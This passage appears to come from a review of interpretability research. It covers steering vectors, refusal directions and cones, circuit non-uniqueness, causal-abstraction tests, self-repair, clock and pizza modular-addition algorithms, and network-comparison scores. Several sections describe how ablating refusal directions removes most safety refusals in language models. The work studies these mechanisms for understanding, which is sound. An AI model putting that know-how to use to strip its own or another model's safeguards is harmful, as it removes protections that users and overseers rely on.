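The entries of the steering vectors provide similar evidence. The average gradient of the score with respect to each entry measures how strongly later layers respond to that entry. Cheng and colleagues kept only the entries with large gradients and set the other 85 to 96 percent to zero, and steering still mostly worked. The entries they kept coincided across the three vectors more often than expected by chance. We would expect this overlap if the later layers respond to much the same part of activation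 space for all three vectors, and the low cosines come mostly from differences in the rest of that space.

### Other layers and other concepts

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, varied the layer instead of the method. They trained steering vectors one layer at a time to improve a model's mathematical reasoning and found that vectors at many layers gave similar gains.

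The vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked mostly by making the response begin with "To". Adding that word to the prompt without steering gave about three quarters of the improvement. The vector one layer earlier acted directly on the unembedding and also through the final layer's MLP and the values of a single attention head. Adding it to the queries or keys of any one head had little effect, which agrees with the refusal results. In Llama 3.1 8B, no single head accounted for the part of the gain that depended on attention.

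These two vectors improve the same behaviour through different mechanisms, partly for the trivial reason that a vector added after the last layer has no heads or MLPs left to act through. That reason doesn't apply to vectors added at earlier layers. Sinii and colleagues measured how an early vector changed the activations at each later layer. The change was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained at that later layer, and they infer that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms.

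A low cosine between two vectors doesn't show whether they act through different circuits, so Sinii and colleagues trained two more vectors, at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither worked as well as the originals. But in Qwen, they found that vectors at all layers except the last had similar effects on the final activations, with cosines of at least 0.75. The vectors may take different paths through the network at first and later converge. A swap test between layers would help check this, at least for the parts of the network that come after both vectors.

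Even vectors for different concepts can act through the same circuit. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added vectors for 500 concepts, such as "bread" and "justice", to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Different vectors activated different features in the first few layers after the injection. These features then suppressed the same set of later features, called gates, which normally promote the answer "No". When the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal values, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

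*Steering Awareness* (2025) found a similar pattern for 18 concepts. Over the later layers, the changes caused by the different vectors all turned steadily towards one direction associated with detection.

This makes the missing control for refusal more important. Vectors for bread and justice share a late mechanism here because both affect the answer to the same yes/no question. The refusal vectors might likewise share a mechanism because they all make the model produce the words of a refusal, not because they carry the same concept. If so, their circuits should differ more in early layers than in late ones, which a layer-by-layer comparison could test.

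The finding that attention patterns play a small role may not hold for every concept either. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) split a vector that makes Llama 3.1 8B more truthful into two parts. The first diverts certain attention heads from the tokens they normally focus on, and the second mostly avoids doing so. At those heads, the second part accounted for 7.4 points of the full vector's 8.4-point gain on a truthfulness test. The first part produced a comparable gain when scaled up to the full vector's length, but it did much more damage to the model's other abilities. Steering may therefore also be able to increase truthfulness by changing where heads attend, though this contributes little to the full vector's effect.

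### Does refusal have one direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues found their single refusal direction using harmful requests, but models also decline requests for other reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of request, including hate speech, requests with missing information and questions that treat the model as a person. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

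Steering along any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often the model refused, but the style of the refusals differed. For example, the direction for missing information produced short expressions of confusion, and the direction for questions about the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human.

Joad and colleagues compare steering with different refusal directions to turning a single control knob. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because at the strengths they tabulate, Gemma 2 9B refused over 90 percent of all requests, harmful or not, so any differences between directions would be hard to see. In Qwen-7B-Chat, one direction produced a refusal rate of only about 50 percent, which makes the directions' effects look less uniform.

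They also broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features appeared in most categories, and others only in one or a few. The shared features would explain why the directions have similar effects on the refusal rate, and the remaining features could account for the differences in style.

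Ablation gave a different result from steering. Removing the direction for safety refusals eliminated most safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30 to 50 percent of requests in categories such as missing information. The model must therefore have other signals that lead to refusal and don't depend on the safety direction.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, go further and argue that refusal has several independent mechanisms. They used gradient descent to search for sets of perpendicular directions whose combinations with positive weights all control refusal too. These combinations form a cone, and they found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

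Perpendicular directions often depended on each other. Removing one reduced the activation's alignment with the other in later layers, probably because those layers compute the second partly from the first. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for pairs in which removing either direction leaves the activation's alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several such directions, each affecting refusal. They also found that removing more of these directions at once had a larger effect, which they take as evidence of distinct mechanisms.

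A single reading mechanism could produce all of these results. For example, a model might have one neuron that adds two entries of the activation and triggers refusal when the sum exceeds 3. A harmful request that sets both entries to 2 gives a sum of 4, so the model refuses. Removing either entry lowers the sum to 2, and the model no longer refuses. Removing the component along any direction between the two axes also lowers the sum to 2 or less, so the axes and the directions between them form a two-dimensional cone. The two axes are independent directions because removing one entry doesn't change the other, and removing both lowers the sum further.

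In this example, different parts of the network may write the signals. One part could set the first entry in response to violent language, while another sets the second in response to a request for illegal goods. The independent directions are better evidence that there are several signals than that different parts of the network read them. Tracing the circuit after each direction would show whether the parts that read the signals differ as well. However, Wollschläger and colleagues note that they optimised all their directions on the same target responses, which could have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

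Models seem to recognise harm and produce a refusal in separate steps. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests has a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the refusal direction. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model in which the harm signal peaked at layer 9. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to that signal at every layer, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

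Some mechanism must turn the judgement of harm into a refusal, but Cheng and colleagues trace connections only from the steering layer onwards, so their circuits leave out anything that happens earlier. Harm also can't be the only input, because the model declines requests with missing information even when they contain nothing harmful. The direction computed from such requests also makes the model refuse others, so quite different judgements could feed the same reading mechanism.

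## Do the usual tests single out one circuit or one algorithm within a network?

Each refusal circuit that Cheng and colleagues found reproduced about 85 percent of steering's effect, but a different set of connections in the same model might reproduce just as much of it. Counting the alternatives requires testing every possible circuit, which is feasible only in tiny networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for a network trained on XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They ran each circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 "perfect" circuits, which gave the right answer for every input.

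They then tried to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. An interpretation gives every neuron a gate and a threshold, and it is valid if each neuron's activation is above its threshold exactly when its gate should output 1. The 85 circuits averaged 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

These numbers are less alarming than they look, because many interpretations differ very little. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from a second XOR network. One of its neurons appears as a NAND gate (0 only if both inputs are 1) in half of them and as a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0) in the other half. Its activation seems to have three levels, so the gate depends on where one puts the threshold:

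| Inputs | Activation | Low threshold (NAND) | High threshold (NOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | High | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |

The neuron tracks how many inputs are 1, and the ambiguity arises from forcing its three levels into two. Other listed interpretations differ only in a gate's output for a combination of values that never occurs. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by connections that do nothing, since the test doesn't penalise extra parts.

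The number of interpretations grows quickly with network size, though. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so a model that has to do many things with the same neurons may have fewer interpretations. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

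### Swapping an intermediate value

The tests so far compare a circuit's output with the right answer. Causal abstraction is stricter because it also compares the intermediate steps of a proposed algorithm with what happens inside the network. Suppose the task is to look at four numbers and say whether "a equals b" and "c equals d" have the same truth value. The proposed algorithm computes p (whether a = b), then q (whether c = d), and outputs "true" if p and q match. The test goes as follows:

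1. Run the algorithm on a base input, (3, 3, 5, 7). Here p is true and q is false, so the output is "false".
2. Run it on a source input, (1, 2, 4, 4), where p is false.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace p with its value from the source. Now p and q are both false, so the output should be "true".
4. Do the same in the network. Copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds p from the source run into the base run, and check whether the network now outputs "true".

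Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree. If it is 100 percent for every intermediate value, the algorithm is perfectly aligned with the network. Makelov and colleagues learned their directions with distributed alignment search, a version of this test in which the part of the network that holds p is a direction or a small set of directions.

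The test can rule out rival algorithms. Suppose the location thought to hold p actually holds a copy of a. If the source is (2, 2, 8, 8), p is true for both the source and the base, so swapping p should leave the base output at "false". But swapping a would pair the source's 2 with the base input's b, which is 3, so the two would no longer match and the output would become "true".

Méloux and colleagues applied this test to XOR networks, looking for each intermediate value in groups of whole neurons. They tried two algorithms on the network with 85 perfect circuits. Both aligned perfectly with it, in a total of 159 different ways. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks in their experiments on size had only one perfect alignment.

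They tried all 56 candidate formulas for XOR on the second network, and four aligned perfectly. Two of these are "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not the case that both or neither are 1". These are the same algorithm with some 0s and 1s relabelled, and they use the same neurons. The other two add a redundant step. None of the four is the other familiar way to compute XOR, "a without b, or b without a". The test therefore greatly narrowed the possible algorithms in this network, but it didn't settle the location, because either of two neurons could hold the value "at least one input is 1".

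### If the map can be any function

Researchers have to decide what counts as "the part of the activation that holds p". It could be a few neurons, a few directions, or an invertible nonlinear function of the whole layer. The function must be invertible so that the experimenter can change p and convert the result back into an activation.

The two agreement detectors described earlier show why this choice matters. Circuit A uses the difference a − b, and circuit B uses the sum a + b. Suppose someone proposes that the layer holding a and b already contains the value "the bits agree". To test this, they take the value from a run on (1, 0), where the bits differ, and put it into a run on (0, 0). The output should change from 1 to 0.

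| What the experimenter copies | New a and b | A outputs | B outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The difference a − b, keeping the sum | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| The sum a + b, keeping the difference | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the bits agree, keeping b | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference and the sum are directions in the layer. Copying the difference gives the right output only in circuit A, and copying the sum gives the right output only in circuit B, so the linear versions of the test distinguish the circuits. The nonlinear version gives the right output in both, and would do so in any later circuit that handles ordinary bits correctly, because the map itself computes whether the bits agree and then produces a new pair of bits to match.

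Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this. If the map may be any invertible function of each layer, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
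- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, a powerful enough map can recover the input from an activation and compute any intermediate value itself. Under the third, it can always find an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. The alignment then gives no information about how the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues also show that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights.

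Their experiments suggest that training can find such maps in practice. They used the task with four numbers (each one a short vector) and a small three-layer network. With linear maps, the test's accuracy dropped sharply at the third layer, which looks like evidence about where the network stores the two comparisons. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at all three layers. The most complex maps even reached over 80 percent accuracy in a network with random weights.

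They also tested Pythia language models on the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues used. The algorithm's intermediate value was the order of the names. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Linear maps were nearly perfect only when the largest model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance during training.

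Much of what makes a successful alignment informative is therefore the restriction to linear maps. That restriction is appropriate if the concept really lies along a direction. But a researcher who assumes linearity can't then cite the alignment as independent evidence for it, and a correct algorithm may fail the test if the network stores the concept nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues also found cases where the linear test scored higher than the network did on the task, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task itself.

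Testing on new kinds of input adds another constraint. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. For an algorithm that copies the first of the four numbers, they couldn't find a perfect map, and accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every map they tried. They attribute this to the maps still being too simple.

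### Do automated searches find the same circuit twice?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run a search several times and compare the results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a simple copying task. The input is a sequence of unrelated words followed by the start of the same sequence, and the model has to predict the word that came next the first time. The task was always the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. The search removed connections one at a time if doing so barely changed the output. Three runs per model for each set of words produced 75 circuits.

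The circuits differed a lot. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared about 37 percent of the connections that appeared in either. Two circuits from the same band shared only about 39 percent, so most of the variation came from rerunning the search on a new sample of words. Circuits for rarer words were slightly larger in the four bigger models, which might suggest that rare words need additional parts of the network.

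To test whether some connections help mainly with rare words, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five bands of words and added those found for only one band. The added connections improved accuracy on other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own. Connections found for at least three of the five bands recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

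The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92 percent on common words, but circuits found with common words scored 72 percent on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the difference in size. They also swapped activations between bands, and the swaps worked almost perfectly in the four larger models. This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because the swaps worked best in late layers (layer 23 of 24 in one model), where the activation may already contain the answer.

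A control experiment strengthens their case. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required recalling a memorised answer. After ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, the same search found circuits with little overlap, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. So the method can detect two mechanisms, at least when they are as different as these.

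The circuit found also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits from five models for six tasks, including addition and school science questions. They used two standard methods for estimating the importance of each component. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23 percent of their components on average, less than the 56 percent shared by circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks.

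They also tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. When the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, deleting a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting another task's circuit with one method, and by 5.4 points more with the other. This is another reason to include an unrelated concept as a control when measuring the overlap between refusal circuits.

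With individual neurons, the gap was 27 to 29 points, so those circuits were much more specific, but they were not consistent across examples of the same task. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 percent of the circuit for any one example, compared with 78 to 89 percent for heads and MLPs. Sparse autoencoder features, tested in only one model, gave results similar to those for neurons.

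Deleting a whole MLP removes everything it does, including computation that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLPs. The lack of specificity may therefore be due more to the size of the units than to a lack of separate mechanisms inside them.

### Several writers for one quantity

A search that removes one component at a time can miss part of the mechanism if several components write the same quantity. Suppose two heads each write "refuse" strongly enough to trigger a refusal. The model still refuses when either head is removed alone, so the search might discard whichever it tests first and keep the other. The order of testing then determines which circuit it finds, and either circuit produces the refusal but omits a head that also contributes in the full model.

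Other components can make up for part of an ablation, a related effect called self-repair. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for completing sentences with the right name, researchers found that ablating the main copying heads makes "backup" heads contribute more. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation between layers of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect.

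The name suggests that the model reacts to damage, but the compensation can be a side effect of something that was already going on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the verdict. They varied the signal in these core neurons and measured how much other units contributed to the right answer. Let λ be 1 when the core signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. The contribution of a typical unit was close to a straight line,

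E = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core and γ is the strength of the link to it. Of 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a reliable link. In 52 of these, γ was negative, so the unit worked against the core. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well.

For example, suppose the core adds 5 to the score for the right answer and another unit adds 1 − 3λ. Normally λ = 1, so the unit adds −2 and the total is 3. If an experimenter removes the core's signal, λ becomes 0, so the unit adds 1 and the total is 1. The score falls by only 2, although the core was adding 5, because the unit's −3λ term has also disappeared. This can look as if the unit has taken over part of the core's role.

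Standard ablations can also do something other than remove the signal. If a neuron's activation is 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, setting it to 0 moves it far past the "false" value. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the effective dose varies between methods and even between prompts, which could help explain why earlier work found self-repair so noisy. They chose units whose output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so the high share that opposed the core may not be typical. They also found the pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit.

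A component can affect its backup indirectly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one after another, ten of Pythia-410M's retrieval heads, which look up information from earlier in the text. As more were removed, the combined backup response grew, and heads that normally suppress copying did so less. Removing only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backup heads did not produce the same response, so the backup heads must react at least partly to changes that reach them by other routes.

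If ablating one component that writes to a concept direction changes little, that component may still be important. Ablating several such components together, or varying each one gradually as Ahmad and colleagues did, is a better test of their importance.

### Does it matter if the circuit isn't unique?

Several different explanations might all be good enough if the goal is to predict or control a model. Méloux and colleagues raise this possibility, and they read Wu and colleagues' reply to Makelov and colleagues partly in this way, since a direction that reliably changes the output is useful whether or not the model normally uses it.

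This is reasonable for inputs and interventions like those already tested. Circuits A and B are equally good for predicting what happens with ordinary bits. But removing a behaviour permanently requires knowing every component that can produce it, because deleting one of two redundant components may leave the behaviour intact. Predicting the model's behaviour in unusual situations also requires knowing which circuit it has.

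Another reply is that much of the variety comes from describing networks in too much detail. The copying circuits support this, since many different lists of connections seem to carry out the same method of copying. So do the four XOR formulas, which all combine "both inputs are 1" with "at least one is 1". In such cases, the algorithm may be much better defined than the list of parts that carry it out.

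Coarser descriptions have problems too. Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLPs are stable, but they barely distinguish addition from science questions. Makou and colleagues found that they could make an incomplete circuit look almost complete by keeping all the outgoing connections of its components instead of only the selected ones, which raised its accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. Méloux and colleagues found that a preference for sparse circuits could not single out one explanation either, and they see little reason to reject a quite different explanation just because it needs one more neuron.

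They also suggest that uniqueness may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different things but predict the same results. The comparison fits some of the alternatives, such as the relabelled XOR formulas, but not circuits A and B, which give different outputs when someone removes a neuron.

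## Do networks with similar representations run the same algorithm?

Projecting an activation onto a concept direction gives only one number. A full record of a network's activations contains far more information, so it might identify the algorithm when a single direction cannot. Researchers have studied this by comparing networks that perform the same task.

The best-studied task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around after a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 12, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. Small networks trained on this task often place the numbers' embeddings (their vectors at the input) on circles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to add numbers using these embeddings.

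### The clock and the pizza

With a modulus of 12, each number is 30 degrees further round the circle than the one before. The clock algorithm adds two numbers by adding their angles. For 8 + 6, it adds 240 and 180 degrees to get 420, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. To do this with coordinates, a network has to multiply them, because cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Attention makes this possible because it multiplies values by attention weights that also depend on the input.

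The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210 degrees. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on one line through the centre, which runs from 30 to 210 degrees, and every other sum has its own line. The network therefore only has to compute which line the midpoint is on. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

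This method needs no multiplication. The answer lies at twice the midpoint's angle t, and cos 2t is close to |cos t| − |sin t|. Two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value.

In idealised form, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

- Clock: cos(30° × (a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Here are the scores for the right answer, 2, for four pairs:

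| Pair | Steps apart on the circle | Angle of midpoint | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 30° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 and 6 | 2 | 210° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 and 3 | 4 | 30° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 and 4 | 6 | None | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on the line for every sum. Modulo 12, the pairs (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 9) all have this midpoint, but their sums are 8, 10 and 0. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, so no two numbers were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones caused the same problem. Networks solve it by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

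Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention was fixed to be equal everywhere. Both arranged the numbers in circles, and both added perfectly. Three tests told them apart:

| Test | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 100% | 91.4% |

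Gradient symmetry measures whether a small change to either number's embedding has the same effect on the scores. In the pizza algorithm it does, because only the average of the two embeddings matters. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one number depends on the other. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs that are the same distance apart. It should be low for the pizza algorithm, because the right answer's score depends on that distance.

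The third test removed everything from the embeddings except a few circles. With a single circle, the fixed-attention network was right only 32.8 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell to zero for pairs separated by certain distances. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on distance.

The pizza formula also explained 99 percent of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores after this removal, and the clock formula explained 75 percent. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) calculates that each formula explains 81 percent of the variance in scores generated by the other. A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it unless someone has also tried the other, and the gap between the two fits here is more informative than either number.

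When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these two extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to make the switch. If this account is right, the circles at the input leave the algorithm open, and the architecture does much to settle it. (Circles aren't guaranteed either. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had them.)

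### One algorithm or two?

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that the two algorithms are one. It compares what networks do to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a sum modulo 12 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. The first remainder narrows the sum to 2, 5, 8 or 11, and the second narrows it to 2, 6 or 10, so the sum must be 2.

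A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but McCracken and colleagues find that neurons do something similar to dividing by factors, though less exact. Each neuron responds to numbers that are close together on one of the circles, which narrows down the answer, and several circles together identify it. The number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention.

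McCracken and colleagues compare this shared method to breadth-first search, which explores a graph one layer of neighbours at a time. Two programs can both use breadth-first search but store the waiting nodes differently, and their machine code may have little in common. Similarly, McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits compute their features very differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock algorithm does not occur in practice. They took the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and grouped the MLP neurons by the circle they use. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed a filled disc, and two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variance. The pizza algorithm should produce a disc, because midpoints fill the inside of the circle,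 while the clock algorithm should produce a ring.

They explain the disc with a theorem about neurons whose input has the form

cos(angle of a + φ) + cos(angle of b + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the group as a whole encodes only the sum of the two points, which gives the disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the group encodes both points separately, in four dimensions. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side learned this four-dimensional version.

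The theorem alone can't rule out the clock, because it covers only neurons that add a term that depends on a to a term that depends on b, and a clock neuron has to respond to a + b. The argument therefore relies on the evidence that real neurons have this form. McCracken and colleagues found that this form fits the first layer very well. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a term that depends on a + b, as the clock requires. They interpret this as attention acting as a weak nonlinearity.

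The two architectures still differ on the older tests. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared large numbers of trained networks using a measure of the distance between distributions. For the inputs that activate neurons most, ordinary and fixed attention were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while each was 0.17 to 0.21 from the networks that receive the embeddings side by side. For gradient symmetry, ordinary and fixed attention were 0.78 apart, and each was about 1.2 to 1.4 from the side-by-side networks. The test doesn't classify every network correctly, but it detects a substantial difference on average. Networks with ordinary attention may mostly use the pizza algorithm, with a little of the clock mixed in.

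Whether these networks run the same algorithm depends on how finely we describe what they do. They all narrow down the answer with several circles, but may differ in how they combine the two numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues even count the four-dimensional networks as using the same overall method, since adding the two points together turns their representation into the disc. At a coarse enough level, every network that adds correctly runs the same algorithm. A finer description is worth having when it predicts something the coarser one doesn't. For example, unlike the description in terms of remainders, the pizza description predicts which sums a network with only one circle left will get wrong.

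A language model that arranges the days of the week in a circle does not necessarily add them modulo 7. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses one base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. The mechanism uses circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

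In all this work, researchers had to work out an algorithm before they could compare networks. Sun and Toneva (2026) try to skip that step in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Because one network can fit several algorithms, they compare two families of networks, each made up of networks that implement the same algorithm. Two algorithms count as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other.

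They estimate this with a score called congruity. For networks X and Y, it works as follows:

1. Make variants of X and of Y by changing things that shouldn't affect the algorithm.
2. Record the activations of all these networks on the same inputs.
3. Measure the distance between two networks by how badly a linear map predicts the activations of one from those of the other. Do this in both directions and take the worse result.
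4. Check whether one version of X is closer to another version of X than to a version of Y. Then check whether a version of Y is closer to another version of Y than to a version of X.
5. Repeat with new variants. Let p be the share of trials in which X was closer to its own kind, and q the share in which Y was. The congruity is 1 − |p + q − 1|.

If X and Y run the same algorithm, their variants should be hard to tell apart. Each network would then be closer to its own kind about half the time, so p and q would be about 0.5 and the congruity about 1. If each network is always closer to its own kind, p and q are 1 and the congruity is 0. If p and q are both 0.8, the congruity is 0.4.

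Sun and Toneva first tested the score on algorithms they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four of which begin by sorting the list. Shorter lists show how three of the six work:

| Solution | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, then check that the gaps between neighbours are equal | Gaps 1, 1: yes | Gaps 1, 0: no |
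| Sort, then check that odd and even numbers alternate | Odd, even, odd: yes | Odd, even, even: no |
| Count how many numbers are smaller than each one, then look for repeated counts | Counts 2, 0, 1: yes | Counts 0, 1, 1: no |

They wrote each solution in a programming language that compiles into a transformer. They then trained 100 variants of each compiled transformer, with 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads per layer, and 32 to 2,048 dimensions. All 600 networks were right at least 96 percent of the time.

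Congruity was high between networks with the same solution and low between networks with different ones. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting solutions and 0.01 between that group and the other two solutions. These scores mean that a network was closer to networks with its own solution in about 79 percent of comparisons within the sorting group and more than 99 percent of comparisons across groups. The higher score within the sorting group reflects the first step that its four solutions share. The 0.43 may overstate how similar different sorting solutions are, because it seems to include comparisons of each solution with itself. If those scored 1, the average between different sorting solutions would be 0.24.

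### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then turned to language models and indirect-object identification, the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues used. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of different sizes share another.

Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with outputs from a sentence in which the names were swapped. They then compared activations on 200 sentences, for models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with the earlier circuit studies. If the result holds up, researchers could study a circuit in Pythia-160M and apply what they learn to the larger Pythia-2.8B.

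But GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and in how they encode word position, so their activations might differ even if their circuits were the same. A better test would compare two models from one family that use different circuits, or models from different families that use the same one. The results also had two unexplained exceptions. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium were unusually congruent, as were Pythia-410M and GPT-2 Small.

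Scores from different experiments aren't comparable either. Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech, and found a congruity of 0.48, which is higher than the average within the sorting group. Congruity rose for full stops and closing brackets, whose prediction depends mostly on grammar.

### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and Toneva also prove three results that connect representations to algorithms. They define the distance between two algorithms as the distance between their families of networks, and the width of a family as the greatest distance between any two of its members.

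The first theorem bounds the distance between two algorithms by the distance between their representations, plus the widths of the two families and some error terms. Suppose the representations are 0.5 apart and the error terms are negligible. If each family has a width of 0.1, the algorithms are at most 0.7 apart. If each has a width of 10, the limit is 20.5, which rules out almost nothing. Similar representations are therefore good evidence of similar algorithms only if the families are narrow, meaning that networks that share an algorithm also have similar activations.

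Conversely, the second theorem shows that if two algorithms are close, their representations must be close too, up to similar errors and a factor for how sharply the representations respond to changes in the circuit. A large difference in representations is therefore evidence of different algorithms. The third theorem shows that when two algorithms differ, a network will usually score as closer to its own family, the networks that run the same algorithm, unless that family is very varied or a member of the other family happens to have similar activations.

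The error terms are small only if a linear map can predict the output from every layer, and every layer from the output. Early layers of a language model contain much information that doesn't reach the output, so the limits may be loose for real models.

The theorems also require a fixed level of description. Sun and Toneva prove that without one, any two networks with the same outputs would count as equivalent, because both fit the description "the input goes in and the answer comes out." The same problem arises with the clock and pizza algorithms.

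The results still give some support to inferring a mechanism from representations, because activations alone were enough to separate six algorithms for one task across networks of very different shapes. But the results don't show that a single direction would be enough. If each of the 600 networks had a direction for "this list passes", any given list would fall on the same side of it in all of them, apart from the few mistakes, whichever algorithm they used. The algorithms differ in their intermediate results, such as the sorted list or the counts of smaller numbers, and these occupy other dimensions or earlier layers.

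The way Sun and Toneva made the variants may also have strengthened the inference. They trained each variant to match the intermediate steps of the original program. Networks that learn the same algorithm independently might store those steps in less similar ways, which would make the families wider and the inference weaker. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the variants differed from the original only in heads outside the circuit.

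### Similar activations, different computations

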